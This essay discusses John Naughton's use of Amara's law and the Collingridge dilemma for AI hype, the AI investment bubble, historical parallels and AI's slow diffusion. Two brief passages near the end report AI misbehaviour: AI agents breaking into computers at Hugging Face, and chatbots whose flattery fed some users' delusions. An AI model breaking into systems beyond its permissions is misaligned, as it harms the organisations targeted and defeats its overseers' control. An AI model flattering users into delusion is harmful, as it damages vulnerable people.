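# John Naughton on AI: Amara's law and the Collingridge dilemma

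## John Naughton and the two ideas

John Naughton is an Irish engineer, academic and journalist who writes the technology column of the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper. The ideas he applies to artificial intelligence include two that are decades older than ChatGPT. Amara's law, named after the American forecaster Roy Amara, is the maxim that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge set out in 1980, is that nobody knows enough about a new technology's effects to justify controlling it, and by the time the effects are plain, control is slow and expensive.

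*John Naughton*, a profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, describes him as a systems engineer by background and a historian of the internet. He is a senior research fellow at the centre. He also lists himself as director of the press fellowship programme at Wolfson College, Cambridge, and emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University. In 2020 he and Steven Connor founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, and he chairs its advisory committee. He has continued to work as both an academic and a journalist. In a 2013 profile, the University of Cambridge quoted him as having "a foot in both graves", a phrase he took from Conor Cruise O'Brien, another Irish *Observer* columnist.

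His books include *A Brief History of the Future* (2000), a history of the internet, and *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg*, which has nine chapters with one big idea in each. He got the number from the psychologist George Miller, who found that short-term memory holds about seven items, plus or minus two. His *Observer* column has long been called "The Networker". He started his blog in 1997 as a sort of private lab notebook and later opened it to the public. Its title, Memex 1.1, refers to a system for linking documents that the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined long before the web. The column and the blog were both still running in late 2026. *Monday 19 October, 2026* (Naughton, 2026) included his latest *Observer* column, in which he argued that women have been more judicious than men about taking up AI. The blog also goes out by email three days a week, according to *Friday 6 November,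 2026* (Naughton, 2026).

He still sees value in computers. Naughton (2015), in *When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"*, called himself an acolyte of Doug Engelbart, the computing pioneer who wanted machines to extend human intellect, or be "power steering for the mind", as he put it.

### Why Naughton looks for frames

Naughton gave his reasons for borrowing ideas in a 2017 talk for Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss large questions. Naughton (2018) took the title *The State of Informed Bewilderment* from the sociologist Manuel Castells. People who follow digital technology are informed, because they are curious and have plenty of material, but bewildered, because they do not understand what it means. If the problem is a lack of understanding, another news story will not help much, and Naughton said he kept asking whether there were "frames that would help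 us to make sense of this".

Naughton also thinks that most writing about technology, including that of his own trade, fits the sociologist Michael Mann's phrase "the sociology of the last five minutes". His *Observer* column *Lessons of history?* gave as examples the next iPhone, the travails of Uber and the new Samsung phone that does not catch fire. He argues that writers with this focus lose the ability to tell whether a development is really new or a variant of something much older. He told Edge that he had written fifty columns a year since 1982, and that trying to escape the last five minutes was a fair description of what he did. His favourite way to do this is to compare the internet with the first decades of printing.

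The talk's second frame, which gets less attention, comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In cybernetics, a system is viable if it can handle the complexity of its surroundings. Institutions have mostly coped by reducing that complexity. Henry Ford offered the Model T in one colour, and universities reduce everything a person might want to learn to a list of courses. The internet made the information environment far more complex than the one these institutions grew up in, and Naughton concluded that many of them probably can no longer manage. He expected painful changes over the next fifty to a hundred years. He was less sure that any of this was new. "I just don't know," he said, after pointing out that a historian would reply that technology has always outrun institutions.

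That hesitation is typical of how he handles general ideas. At the time of the talk he was publishing online a set of 95 theses about technology, in imitation of Martin Luther, and he explained that a thesis is a strong, clear statement meant to start an argument. Its author need not believe it. Amara's law can reasonably be treated as a thesis too, since Amara himself did not regard it as a law.

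### Amara's law

Amara (1925–2007) joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952 and stayed for 18 years. He worked there with Naughton's hero, Engelbart, on the proposals that led to Engelbart's own research centre, according to Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague. In 1970 Amara became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit group that helps companies and governments think about the long term.

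The usual wording of Amara's law is "We tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and ..." Nobody seems to know when Amara first said it. *Amara's Law*, an entry on the curiosities website Futility Closet, gives the year 1978 but no occasion or publication. The best testimony is from Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara for more than a decade from 1984. Matt Ridley printed Saffo's recollection as a footnote to *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, a column for the London *Times*. Saffo believed that the first instance was in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Amara did not name the law after himself and was uncomfortable when others did. He thought of it as a fairly obvious observation.

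He was not the first to make it, either. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people tend to overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Licklider called this "a modern maxim", so it presumably predates his book. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, records that Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that used two years and ten years. Saffo thought that vaguer forms went back to the early 1900s, and credited Amara with a crisp wording and an explicit link to business forecasting.

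Unlike Licklider's maxim, Amara's law specifies no time spans. This makes it hard to refute, because a believer can assign any disappointment to the short run and any success to the long run. Ridley tried to supply numbers, reckoning that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little over twenty, but get it about right at fifteen. His own example of electricity fits this badly. He wrote that inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos, turbines and motors by 1885, yet electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century. By his formula, expectations should have been about right in about 1900, before most of the transformation had happened.

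So the law helps identify two mistakes, but it is not much use for predicting when changes will happen. In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein explains where each mistake comes from.

The short-run mistake is to ignore mundane obstacles. A new product leaves a laboratory, where the problem is well defined and everyone wants the same thing, and enters organisations whose departments have separate budgets and priorities. It has to get past purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training and staff who like their routines. Greenstein's example is VideaHealth, a company whose software spots cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but coloured overlays on the X-rays sold them on the product, because they could show these to patients, who otherwise tend to leave without getting the cavity filled. VideaHealth learned this from dentists and changed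 its design. Every trade that might use a technology needs similar discoveries, so early forecasts look much too fast even if the engineers were right about what the machine could do.

The long-run mistake is to ignore how effects compound. Greenstein's example is digital music. MP3 compression solved the technical problem of sending songs over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no licences and no workable way to pay. Revenues fell and lawsuits followed. An observer could reasonably have concluded that digital music was oversold. Over the next two decades, standard licensing terms, the iPod and iTunes, then smartphones and subscriptions each built on what was already there, and together they changed how people make, find and pay for music. No company had planned the result. Predicting it would have meant predicting a long series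 of decisions by people who were reacting to one another, and Greenstein doubts that the necessary knowledge existed in any one place.

He traces both mistakes to the habit of looking at the technology and not at the economy it enters. That seems right but incomplete, because electricity and digital music both succeeded. Greenstein treats early disappointment as delay, "not failure", but some inventions continue to disappoint. Amara's law gives no way to tell the two kinds apart while the disappointment lasts. Ridley's advice allows for this, since he recommends being wary of both the first hype and the scepticism that follows.

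### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge worked at Aston University in Birmingham and belonged to the generation that founded the academic study of science and technology in society. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) starts from the observation that people understand the material world well enough to build remarkable things, but understand very poorly what those things will do to social life. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". The technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2012) quoted this sentence, Collingridge's best known, in *The Collingridge Dilemma*.

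The dilemma combines an information problem, that nobody can foresee a technology's effects until people use it widely, with a power problem, that by then the technology is hard to change. Collingridge used the word "entrenchment" for the way investment, habits and interests grow up around a technology as its use spreads, until changing it means changing them too.

The car is a simple example. When few people owned one, a government could easily have imposed almost any rule on it, but had no good way of knowing which rules it would later want. *Locked into the car* (2018), a study for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), reports that cars brought more freedom, but also congestion, accidents, sedentary lives and a great deal of land given over to vehicles. Mass adoption brought roads, car parks and repair facilities, which made the car hard to replace. A government that now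 wants fewer cars has to deal with suburbs whose residents cannot get to work without one.

According to the same study, almost a third of the new cars that Australians bought in 2013 were sport utility vehicles, yet the usual estimate of yearly gains in small-car fuel efficiency left them out, which skewed the average. Ignorance does not simply give way to knowledge as a technology ages, since people could still be misinformed about the car's effects after more than a century because of how they chose to count. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes the related criticism that Collingridge's formula, which stresses what comes first and what comes later, understates the depth of the tension between knowledge and control.

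Collingridge argued that forecasts of social effects are so poor that it is a mistake to count on better ones, and that people should instead make decisions they can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. Many people who cite the dilemma leave out this advice and treat it only as a reason to despair or to regulate early. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of his work, complain that later writers have cited the dilemma far more than they have engaged with his advice.

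The remedy addresses the power problem but leaves much of the information problem unsolved. Collingridge defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, and wanted it to be low. When nobody can estimate it in advance, the option with low fixed costs is safer because less money is lost if it fails. It also helps if people can discover an error quickly and it does little harm in the meantime. He wanted societies to keep several technical options available so that they didn't depend on one. A system of many small units is easier to redirect than one made up of a few enormous units that need specialised infrastructure and take years to build. His case studies of inflexibility included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle.

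His "hedging circle" argument shows why he distrusted forecasts so much. Energy planners assume high growth in demand to be safe, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast looks sound and the planners build again. Efficiency and smaller local supply are never properly tried, because the planners think the main harm from a wrong forecast would be a shortage.

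Large, rigid systems are often cheaper to run once they work, so a society that avoids them gives up those savings to protect itself against error. Collingridge accepted this trade-off and went further, arguing that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they would prevail against powerful interests. The gap is serious because entrenchment consists partly of such interests. Firms and experts with a stake in an established technology have good reason to resist the cheap corrections he recommended. Competition can make entrenchment worse, as rivals race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives.

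Amara's law and the Collingridge dilemma both stem from people's limited foresight, but they describe different problems. Amara's law is about errors of expectation, which forecasters could presumably reduce by paying more attention to obstacles and compounding. The Collingridge dilemma is a problem of timing. Even a regulator swayed by neither hype nor cynicism would lack facts early on and leverage later. The dilemma arises only for people who want control, so an investor can make both of the mistakes in Amara's law without facing it.

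## Overestimating the short run: AI hype and the investment bubble

Greenstein argued that forecasters overestimate the short run because they leave out obstacles. Naughton adds that people also overestimate AI because most of them learn about it from the companies that sell it, through journalists who do too little to check what those companies tell them.

### The industry's story in the press

He made this case in an *Observer* column of January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. *Media credulity and AI hype*, the extract he posted on Memex 1.1, called artificial intelligence a loosely defined and mostly misunderstood term. But one form of it, machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data, was already affecting most people, and the technology giants that owned it meant to increase that effect enormously. To help them do so, they said that AI might bring glitches and the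 odd regrettable downside but would be good for humanity on balance, that nobody could stop it, and that they took ethics very seriously. Naughton described this story as one part fact, three parts "self-serving corporate cant" and one part fantasy from geeks "who regularly inhale their own exhaust".

Naughton's evidence about the press came from a new study by the Reuters Institute in Oxford of how mainstream British media covered AI. He recommended it on Memex 1.1 as "really valuable", under a heading about industry hype skewing people's view of AI. Five years later, in Memex 1.1's *Wednesday 29 May, 2024* (2024), he quoted a summary of research which found that industry sources tended to lead the coverage, and that reporters often took claims about AI's present and future abilities at face value. "Growl," he wrote, adding that it was comforting to have his view confirmed but depressing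 that journalism wasn't doing its job.

This research is good evidence of where the stories come from but weaker evidence that they are wrong, because an interested party can still be right. Of the claims in Naughton's 2019 summary, the one about continuing progress has held up well, since the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2019. It is still unclear whether AI is good for humanity on balance.

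Credulous reporting also does not fully explain Amara's law. Companies have as much reason to exaggerate what AI will do in twenty years as what it will do in two, so credulous reporting alone would lead people to overestimate the long run as well. For people to underestimate it instead, something has to turn believers into sceptics, most likely disappointment.

### The hype cycle and Hofstadter's law

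Naughton has used the hype cycle, a diagram by the consultancy Gartner, in at least two columns on generative AI. It plots expectations of a technology against time. After some trigger, expectations shoot up to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb gently to a plateau, where the technology is in ordinary productive use. The diagram roughly illustrates Amara's law, with expectations too high at the peak and too low in the trough.

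In August 2023 Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle, at least for sales technology. Smithers (2023) passed this on in *the AI bubble, again*, a post to a discussion list for humanities scholars, but remarked that he found about as much truth in marketing insights as in horoscopes. He has a point, because the curve has no dates and every technology that follows it to the end recovers. A reader therefore cannot use it to tell whether a technology in the trough will recover or fail, and Amara's law has the same defect.

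Companies and investors can also have different expectations of AI at the same time. In July 2026 Naughton's quotation of the day, as listed in bubbles.town's *Memex 1.1*, was about large companies that had given everyone Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. This had "mostly failed", and the companies had moved on to pilots and trials, which had only limited success outside a few industries such as law. Those companies seem to have been in the trough of the hype cycle while investors were still near its peak.

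Naughton has also recommended Hofstadter's law to readers as a corrective. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that things always take longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. He was thinking of computer chess, where people had predicted a machine world champion within ten years and, ten years later, still thought it was at least ten years away. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

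Taken literally, the law is useless for planning, because no allowance is ever enough. As a warning, it is more specific than Amara's because it concerns only delay, not the size of the eventual effect. It fits the companies struggling with Copilot better than it fits the laboratories, whose models have improved quickly. Naughton seems aware of the difference. In May 2026 he quoted Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review*, who thought AI was both far better than many people realise and still pretty bad at a lot of things they care about. Heaven advised anyone betting on either side to remember this.

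### What the bubble might leave behind

Naughton's fullest treatment of AI as a financial bubble is his *Observer* column from the last days of 2023. Enthusiasm for AI had already cooled a little by then. He posted an extract from the column in Memex 1.1's *Monday 1 January, 2024* (2024), where he also quoted a *Financial Times* editorial which found that few compelling business uses had emerged and that Microsoft's AI-assisted search engine had not weakened Google's dominance.

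The column's argument rests on a claim by William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, that technological innovation ends in speculation. Nobody can calculate the return on a network that has no users yet, so prudent investors hold back, and the money comes from people carried away by the prospect of getting rich, who then build too much. Janeway had made the same argument in the *Spectator* after the dotcom crash, when he wrote that every wave of transformational technology for 250 years had come with a bubble that paid for too much infrastructure. One of his examples was the roughly 80,000 miles of railway track that American companies laid in the 1880s.

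Naughton took the railways and the dotcom boom as his precedents. Drawing on the economist Brad DeLong, he argued that investors were ruined but the networks they had paid for stayed useful. He therefore asked what will be left when any technology bubble bursts, "Because they always do." He allowed that it was wonderful that AI helped people who could not string sentences together and let teenagers playing Dungeons & Dragons illustrate their characters, even with six fingers. But most people were using it for free, and he wondered what historians of the next century would regard as its enduring legacy.

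To show how much money was involved, Naughton cited a report that Microsoft planned to buy 150,000 specialised chips at $30,000 each. That comes to $4.5 billion, not including the buildings to house them or the electricity to run them.

The extract does not mention Amara, but Naughton's argument resembles Amara's law in that too much money is going into AI now, while its later effect is unknown and perhaps large. The column's headline was that "we don't know what AI's long-term impact will be".

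"They always do" is a weaker claim about bubbles than it sounds. People mostly settle on the word "bubble" after a crash, so any list of past bubbles will consist of things that burst. In early 2024 a reader raised a version of this problem by asking Naughton how anyone would know. His answer, which he introduced in Memex 1.1's *Monday 15 April, 2024* (2024), used five stages from the financial website Investopedia: displacement, boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic. The displacement was easy to identify as the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The headline on his answer said that the AI bubble was "only heading in one direction". But people who forecast crashes can also underestimate how long they take to arrive, and more than two years later the panic had not come. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?*, an essay from 2026, expected OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic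 to sell shares to the public at valuations of around $1 trillion each.

DeLong's consolation also leaves out some of the harm. American railway companies borrowed so heavily that many went bankrupt when investors stopped buying their bonds, bringing down one of New York's biggest banks. According to EconoFact, a website on economic policy, this led to the panic of 1873. The journalist Derek Thompson, comparing the AI boom with the transcontinental lines, quotes the historian Richard White's judgement that they "created modernity as much by their failure as their success". White's list of what they left behind includes two depressions and environmental harm. Later generations got to use the railways, but many of the people who lost savings or jobs because of them had never bought a railway share.

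### Chips are not railway track

The main objection to the railway comparison is that AI money goes largely into things that do not last. Track laid too early can still be used when traffic grows, as can the optical fibre that telecommunications companies buried during the dotcom boom. A chip loses value every year, even if unused, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Estimates of the hardware's lifespan vary a good deal. In the *Irish Examiner* opinion piece *History tells us betting on AI bubble is a bad idea*, O'Mahony gave a projected life of three to ten years for the parts in data centres, which is short compared with that of a railway.

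Running costs make the objection stronger. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the December 2023 essay from which Naughton took the Dungeons & Dragons players, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow divided bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that do not. He put WorldCom in the first group because, although it was a huge fraud, it left fibre in the ground, and cryptocurrency in the second because it left only bad digital art and a few programmers who had learned a useful language. Doctorow feared that AI might be closer to cryptocurrency, because a large model costs money every time somebody asks it a question. Someone who bought a bankrupt company's servers for very little might still be unable to afford the electricity to run them.

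The servers would therefore stay on only if there were enough paying customers, and Doctorow doubted that there were. Some uses of AI, such as drawing fantasy characters, tolerate mistakes but earn little, while others are valuable but require accuracy. He couldn't think of any use that was both low in stakes and high in revenue. He argued that a radiologist who uses AI properly should examine the X-ray for as long as before, then look again if the AI's reading differs. This improves the diagnosis but raises its price, whereas companies were selling AI as a way to do more with fewer staff.

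An early commenter on the essay brought up programming assistants, which the scheme seems not to account for. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so many of the assistant's mistakes are easy to catch, and programmers' time is expensive.

The best reply to the objection about chips is to concede it and look for the bubble's legacy elsewhere. Doctorow himself thought the most important legacy of the dotcom boom was people. Companies had lured huge numbers of young people out of university and taught them to build websites. After the crash, many of them stayed in San Francisco, where rents and second-hand servers were suddenly cheap, and made things because they were useful or fun. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* adds inventions to the list. The bubble mattered because so many of them came at once. One allowed web pages to update without reloading, which let people work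 in the browser as well as read in it and eventually loosened Microsoft's hold on personal computing.

The shells and grid connections of data centres should also outlast several generations of chips. Doctorow expected small models that run on ordinary computers to remain, along with people who know how to handle data on a large scale. But he added that companies had derived the small models from the big ones, so if nobody could afford big models any longer, better small ones might stop appearing.

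On balance, the reply holds for society but not for investors. Skills and techniques can outlive a crash, but a shareholder cannot sell them. Chips also have a short life. The new owners of a bankrupt railway could run trains on the old track for decades, while the new owners of a bankrupt data centre would face a large bill for replacement chips within a few years. None of this matters much if the chips earn back their cost before they are obsolete, which depends on revenue.

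### Investment ahead of revenue

Naughton's quotation of the day on 22 June 2026 was a line attributed to Keynes: "The markets are moved by animal spirits, and not by reason". He told readers to compare it with "the current AI 'investment' bubble". He offered no argument in the post, which is listed on bubbles.town, but his quotation marks around "investment" leave little doubt that he is sceptical.

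By then many others shared his concern. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, a *Financial Times* column, Thornhill (2025) listed the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks among those warning that share valuations had reached levels last seen before the dotcom crash. Technology investors replied by distinguishing good industrial bubbles from bad financial ones, but Thornhill thought AI was probably both. Naughton's own sources were divided or unsure. In *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, Janeway (2025) saw speculation running ahead of productivity gains. In *Bubbles Productive and Unproductive*, DeLong (2025) quoted Janeway on the "productive bubbles" of the past and admitted he could not see how this one would turn out.

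Naughton's example of $4.5 billion now looks small. New Left Review describes the mobilisation of capital for AI as unprecedented in the history of capitalism. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) reports that the market value of Nvidia, which sells over 90 per cent of the specialised chips that large language models run on, reached $4.9 trillion in October 2025. That market value reflects investors' expectations of future profits, which may be wrong, rather than money spent on AI.

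American Affairs calls both the technology and the expectations unrealistic, and these claims need different evidence. In the passage DeLong quoted, Janeway mentioned a growing number of reports of disappointing returns from AI's business applications. Those reports are evidence about what the technology does for companies now. Whether the expectations are excessive depends on how fast revenue grows in the future.

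A hypothetical company with revenue of $10 billion a year has promised to spend $150 billion. That is fifteen years' revenue if the company never grows, but if revenue doubles every year, it takes in the whole sum in four years (10 + 20 + 40 + 80). The same commitment looks reckless or fairly ordinary depending on the growth rate, which nobody knows and which cannot be predicted from Amara's law.

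High valuations and large spending plans therefore show that investors and companies expect enormous demand, but they can't show that this expectation is too high, because most of the period it covers is still in the future. In *The AI Investment Cycle*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Goswami (2026) accepts that investment far exceeds revenue but considers this neither unusual nor necessarily irrational. That is reasonable up to a point, since a railway company has to pay for track before it can sell tickets.

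Investors can also be right about a technology and still lose money. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, recalls an earlier boom whose enthusiasts correctly predicted that a technology would transform the economy, and points out that such a transformation does not necessarily bring profits to the companies at the cutting edge. If AI follows that pattern, the damage will depend largely on who lent the money. New Left Review distinguishes a stock market bubble in AI from a credit bubble underneath it, and considers the credit bubble more dangerous because defaults spread from lender to lender, as they did in 1873.

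It also matters how long the money is tied up. Ridley reckons that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little over twenty. A company that signs a thirty-year lease on a data centre is therefore committed through both periods, and will have to replace the chips several times before the lease ends.

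## Underestimating the long run: printing, spreadsheets and ChatGPT

Naughton stated the maxim in print in 2008, 2010 and 2023, each time without naming Amara. In 2008 he called it the First Law of Technology, in 2010 he presented it as something "we've learned from the history of communications technology", and in 2023 he gave it no name. Each time he was most interested in its second half, about the long run. His favourite evidence for the maxim is the printing press.

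### The pollster on the bridge

"Thanks, Gutenberg – but we're too pressed for time to read" appeared in the *Observer* on 27 January 2008, and the NZ Herald also ran it. Naughton started with what people at the time could see of printing's effects. Within forty years of Gutenberg's first Bible, printers had produced between eight and 24 million books, representing 30,000 titles. In 1500 the German humanist Sebastian Brandt marvelled that books once fit for a king now lay in modest houses, and that there was nothing children did not know.

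Naughton wrote that printing changed society far more than people expected at the time. It let lay people read the Bible for themselves, which undermined the authority of the Catholic Church and fuelled the Reformation. It also let scientists spread their ideas quickly and accurately, and created new classes of clerks, teachers and intellectuals. Naughton argued that it even lengthened childhood. In a culture of speech, a child could communicate competently by about seven, which is why the Vatican made seven the age of reason. Reading takes longer to learn and needs schools, so childhood stretched to 12 or 14.

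Naughton compared Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, to Gutenberg, and thought it would be decades before anyone understood what Berners-Lee had done. He had some early evidence, which he called a "tiny inkling", from a study by the British Library and University College London. The study drew on five years of website logs and found that people were skimming titles, contents pages and abstracts instead of reading.

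In June 2010 Naughton turned the same history into a thought experiment in *The internet*, an essay the Mail & Guardian took from the *Guardian*'s website. A pollster stands on the bridge in Mainz in 1472, 17 years after the first printed Bibles, and asks passers-by to rate, from one to five, how likely Gutenberg's invention is to undermine the Church, power the Reformation, enable modern science, create new professions and change people's idea of childhood. The poll is absurd because nobody in Mainz could have foreseen these effects. Naughton was writing 17 years after the web went mainstream, and he concluded it would be just as absurd for him to pretend to know its long-term impact.

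He ended with the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai, who supposedly replied, when asked about the French Revolution, that it was too early to say. Chas Freeman, an American diplomat who was present at the 1972 conversation, later explained that Zhou had been talking about the French protests of 1968. If so, Zhou was declining to judge events that were four years old, the same age as ChatGPT in late 2026.

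The Mainz poll is a good argument for modesty, because it shows that people in the middle of a great change can miss its most important consequences even when they know that something big is happening. But it supports Amara's law less well than it seems to. If nobody can know what the web will do in the long run, nobody can know that today's guesses are too low. To conclude that we underestimate the web, Naughton has to assume that it is one of the technologies that transform societies. He was open about this, and made his conclusion conditional on the change being comparable to Gutenberg's.

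Printing is also an example chosen with hindsight. Historians remember it because it changed the world, but a pollster could have asked about plenty of other inventions that came to nothing, and the people who dismissed those would have been right. In *How much changed when printing arrived?* (2012), a blog post about Naughton's article, a student objected that a law needs more than one example to be even remotely useful. The student also wondered how anyone could verify a claim about a long run that lasts several centuries.

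The first half of the law only partly fits printing. Naughton called the short-term impact extraordinary, so contemporaries had good reason to be impressed. But Brandt's remark about children was certainly an exaggeration, since most of them could not read. *What comes next?* (2008), another reader's response to the article, points out that in theory everyone now had the chance to learn, but the reality was "somewhat different".

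The economist W. Brian Arthur, whose theory of technology Naughton discussed in another *Observer* column, gives a better reason to expect surprises. According to Experientia's *We are ignoring the new machine age at our peril*, a summary of that column, Arthur thinks that new technologies are combinations of earlier ones, and that these combinations bring radical breaks nobody could have anticipated. This is plausible because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. Ten technologies can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so a forecaster who considers each invention separately will miss more and more as technologies accumulate. Most of the pairs will be useless, though, and the theory does not help anyone identify the ones that matter.

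### As mundane as Excel

Naughton's *Observer* column on ChatGPT came out in January 2023, little more than a month after the chatbot's release. He wrote that people grossly underestimate the long-term effects of new technologies of this kind. He then predicted that ChatGPT would become a mundane accessory, like Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel, and called it "at best" an assistant. On a first reading, he seems to make the mistake he warns against.

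The prediction about Excel can be defended, because "mundane" describes how people feel about a tool, and they can depend heavily on one that bores them. Naughton made this point in a 2010 Mail & Guardian essay, which begins by describing how the internet went from something exotic to a "boring utility, like mains electricity or running water", while people came to depend on it totally and stopped being curious about it. His example was Estonia, where a sustained attack on the network more or less shut the country down for two weeks in 2007.

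Spreadsheets have a similar history. VisiCalc, the first one for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, and within a few decades companies and governments were using its successors for budgets, forecasts and much else. In the autumn of 2020, England's public health agency left nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests out of its daily figures because files in an old Excel format had run out of rows. Probably no one ever decided that the country's defence against an epidemic should depend on a spreadsheet. Staff used Excel because it was available and they knew how it worked. If ChatGPT is the next Excel in this sense, Naughton was forecasting enormous influence, and the two halves of his column are consistent.

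"At best" is harder to defend, because it puts a ceiling on what the machine can do. It was a fair description of the chatbot people were using in January 2023, which often made things up and had no reliable way of checking its own work. An assistant is also what Naughton's hero Engelbart wanted a computer to be. But the comparison with Excel leaves out that large language models have gained new abilities as well as new users. A spreadsheet today does much the same job as one in 1990, and most of its long-run effect came from people finding new uses for it.

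Another of Naughton's 2023 columns had the headline "Programmers, beware: ChatGPT has ruined your magic trick". ChatGPT sounds like more than an accessory there, but editors usually write the headlines, so the wording may not be Naughton's. The trick is presumably getting a computer to do something new, which a person can now attempt by asking in plain English. The two columns are still more alike than they seem, because Excel had already let millions of office workers write what were in effect small programs without thinking of themselves as programmers.

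Naughton still prefers to see AI as something that people build and configure. On 6 November 2026 he recommended Erik Larson's analysis of the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, calling it the "best overview I've seen". Larson argued that when an AI system does something unexpected, people should first ask technical questions about its prompt, its objective and the tools it had permission to use. These questions are sensible however capable the system is, but the answers will be longer for an agent that breaks into another company's computers than for a spreadsheet.

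### What AI can do and what it has changed

The description of AI as "at best" an assistant was out of date within four years, judged by what AI can do. Agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*, a weekly survey of AI news, that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics.

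Nobody who called ChatGPT an assistant in January 2023 meant that it might help settle the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI's part in the proof could still be called assistance. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, describes the proof as AI-assisted and admires how human Alpöge's note announcing it is.

Predicted limits of this kind have often been wrong. In early December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography, the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, added a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered in advance, and that anyone with a list of what AI will "only" do "is reasoning from a bad premise".

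The effects on the economy look different. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of the extra work may yet lead to releases, and some may be code that nobody needed. A forecaster who looked only at coding activity would have badly overestimated how much reached users.

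The most developed explanation for such a gap is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. They expect AI's effects to be transformative but to take decades, because each stage has its own speed limit. Their examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet.

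*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a follow-up to the essay, gives some idea of how slow the later stages can be. It reports that nearly a year after companies first released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, hardly anybody was using them. Use rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. Institutions can take far longer than users. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

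This helps explain why mathematics moved so much faster than software. A proof is finished once Lean has checked it, even if nobody changes how they work, whereas somebody has to review a program, release it and persuade people to install it. The same reasoning suggests that harmful uses may spread faster than helpful ones, since a thief can benefit from a new tool without the staff retraining that a hospital needs.

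Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a modern counterpart to Naughton's Mainz poll. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", while those about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as he has conceded. Few people foresaw that users would take chatbots as companions, or that chatbots' flattery would feed some users' delusions. Many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, but as of September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had not happened. People thus missed some effects and expected others that had not appeared, which fits the pollster's "we don't know" better than a law that people always guess too low.

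Their own thesis is hard to test. They wrote that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it, because they predict slow effects even if abilities advance quickly. That position is consistent, and they also refused to count the disappointment over GPT-5 as evidence for the thesis. But it means the Riemann proof cannot count as evidence against it. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The critique is right about the logic, since a process that doubles at regular intervals also looks gradual at first.

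According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The agents of late 2026 come close to this, at least in programming, though people could disagree about whether they are "fairly general-purpose".

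In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still held in November that human and organisational change would set the pace, but their emphasis has changed. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had little to say about AI systems improving themselves because the obstacles outside the systems would remain. The 2026 essay, which announces a new research organisation, lists the prospects of such self-improvement first among the subjects on which the world needs evidence.

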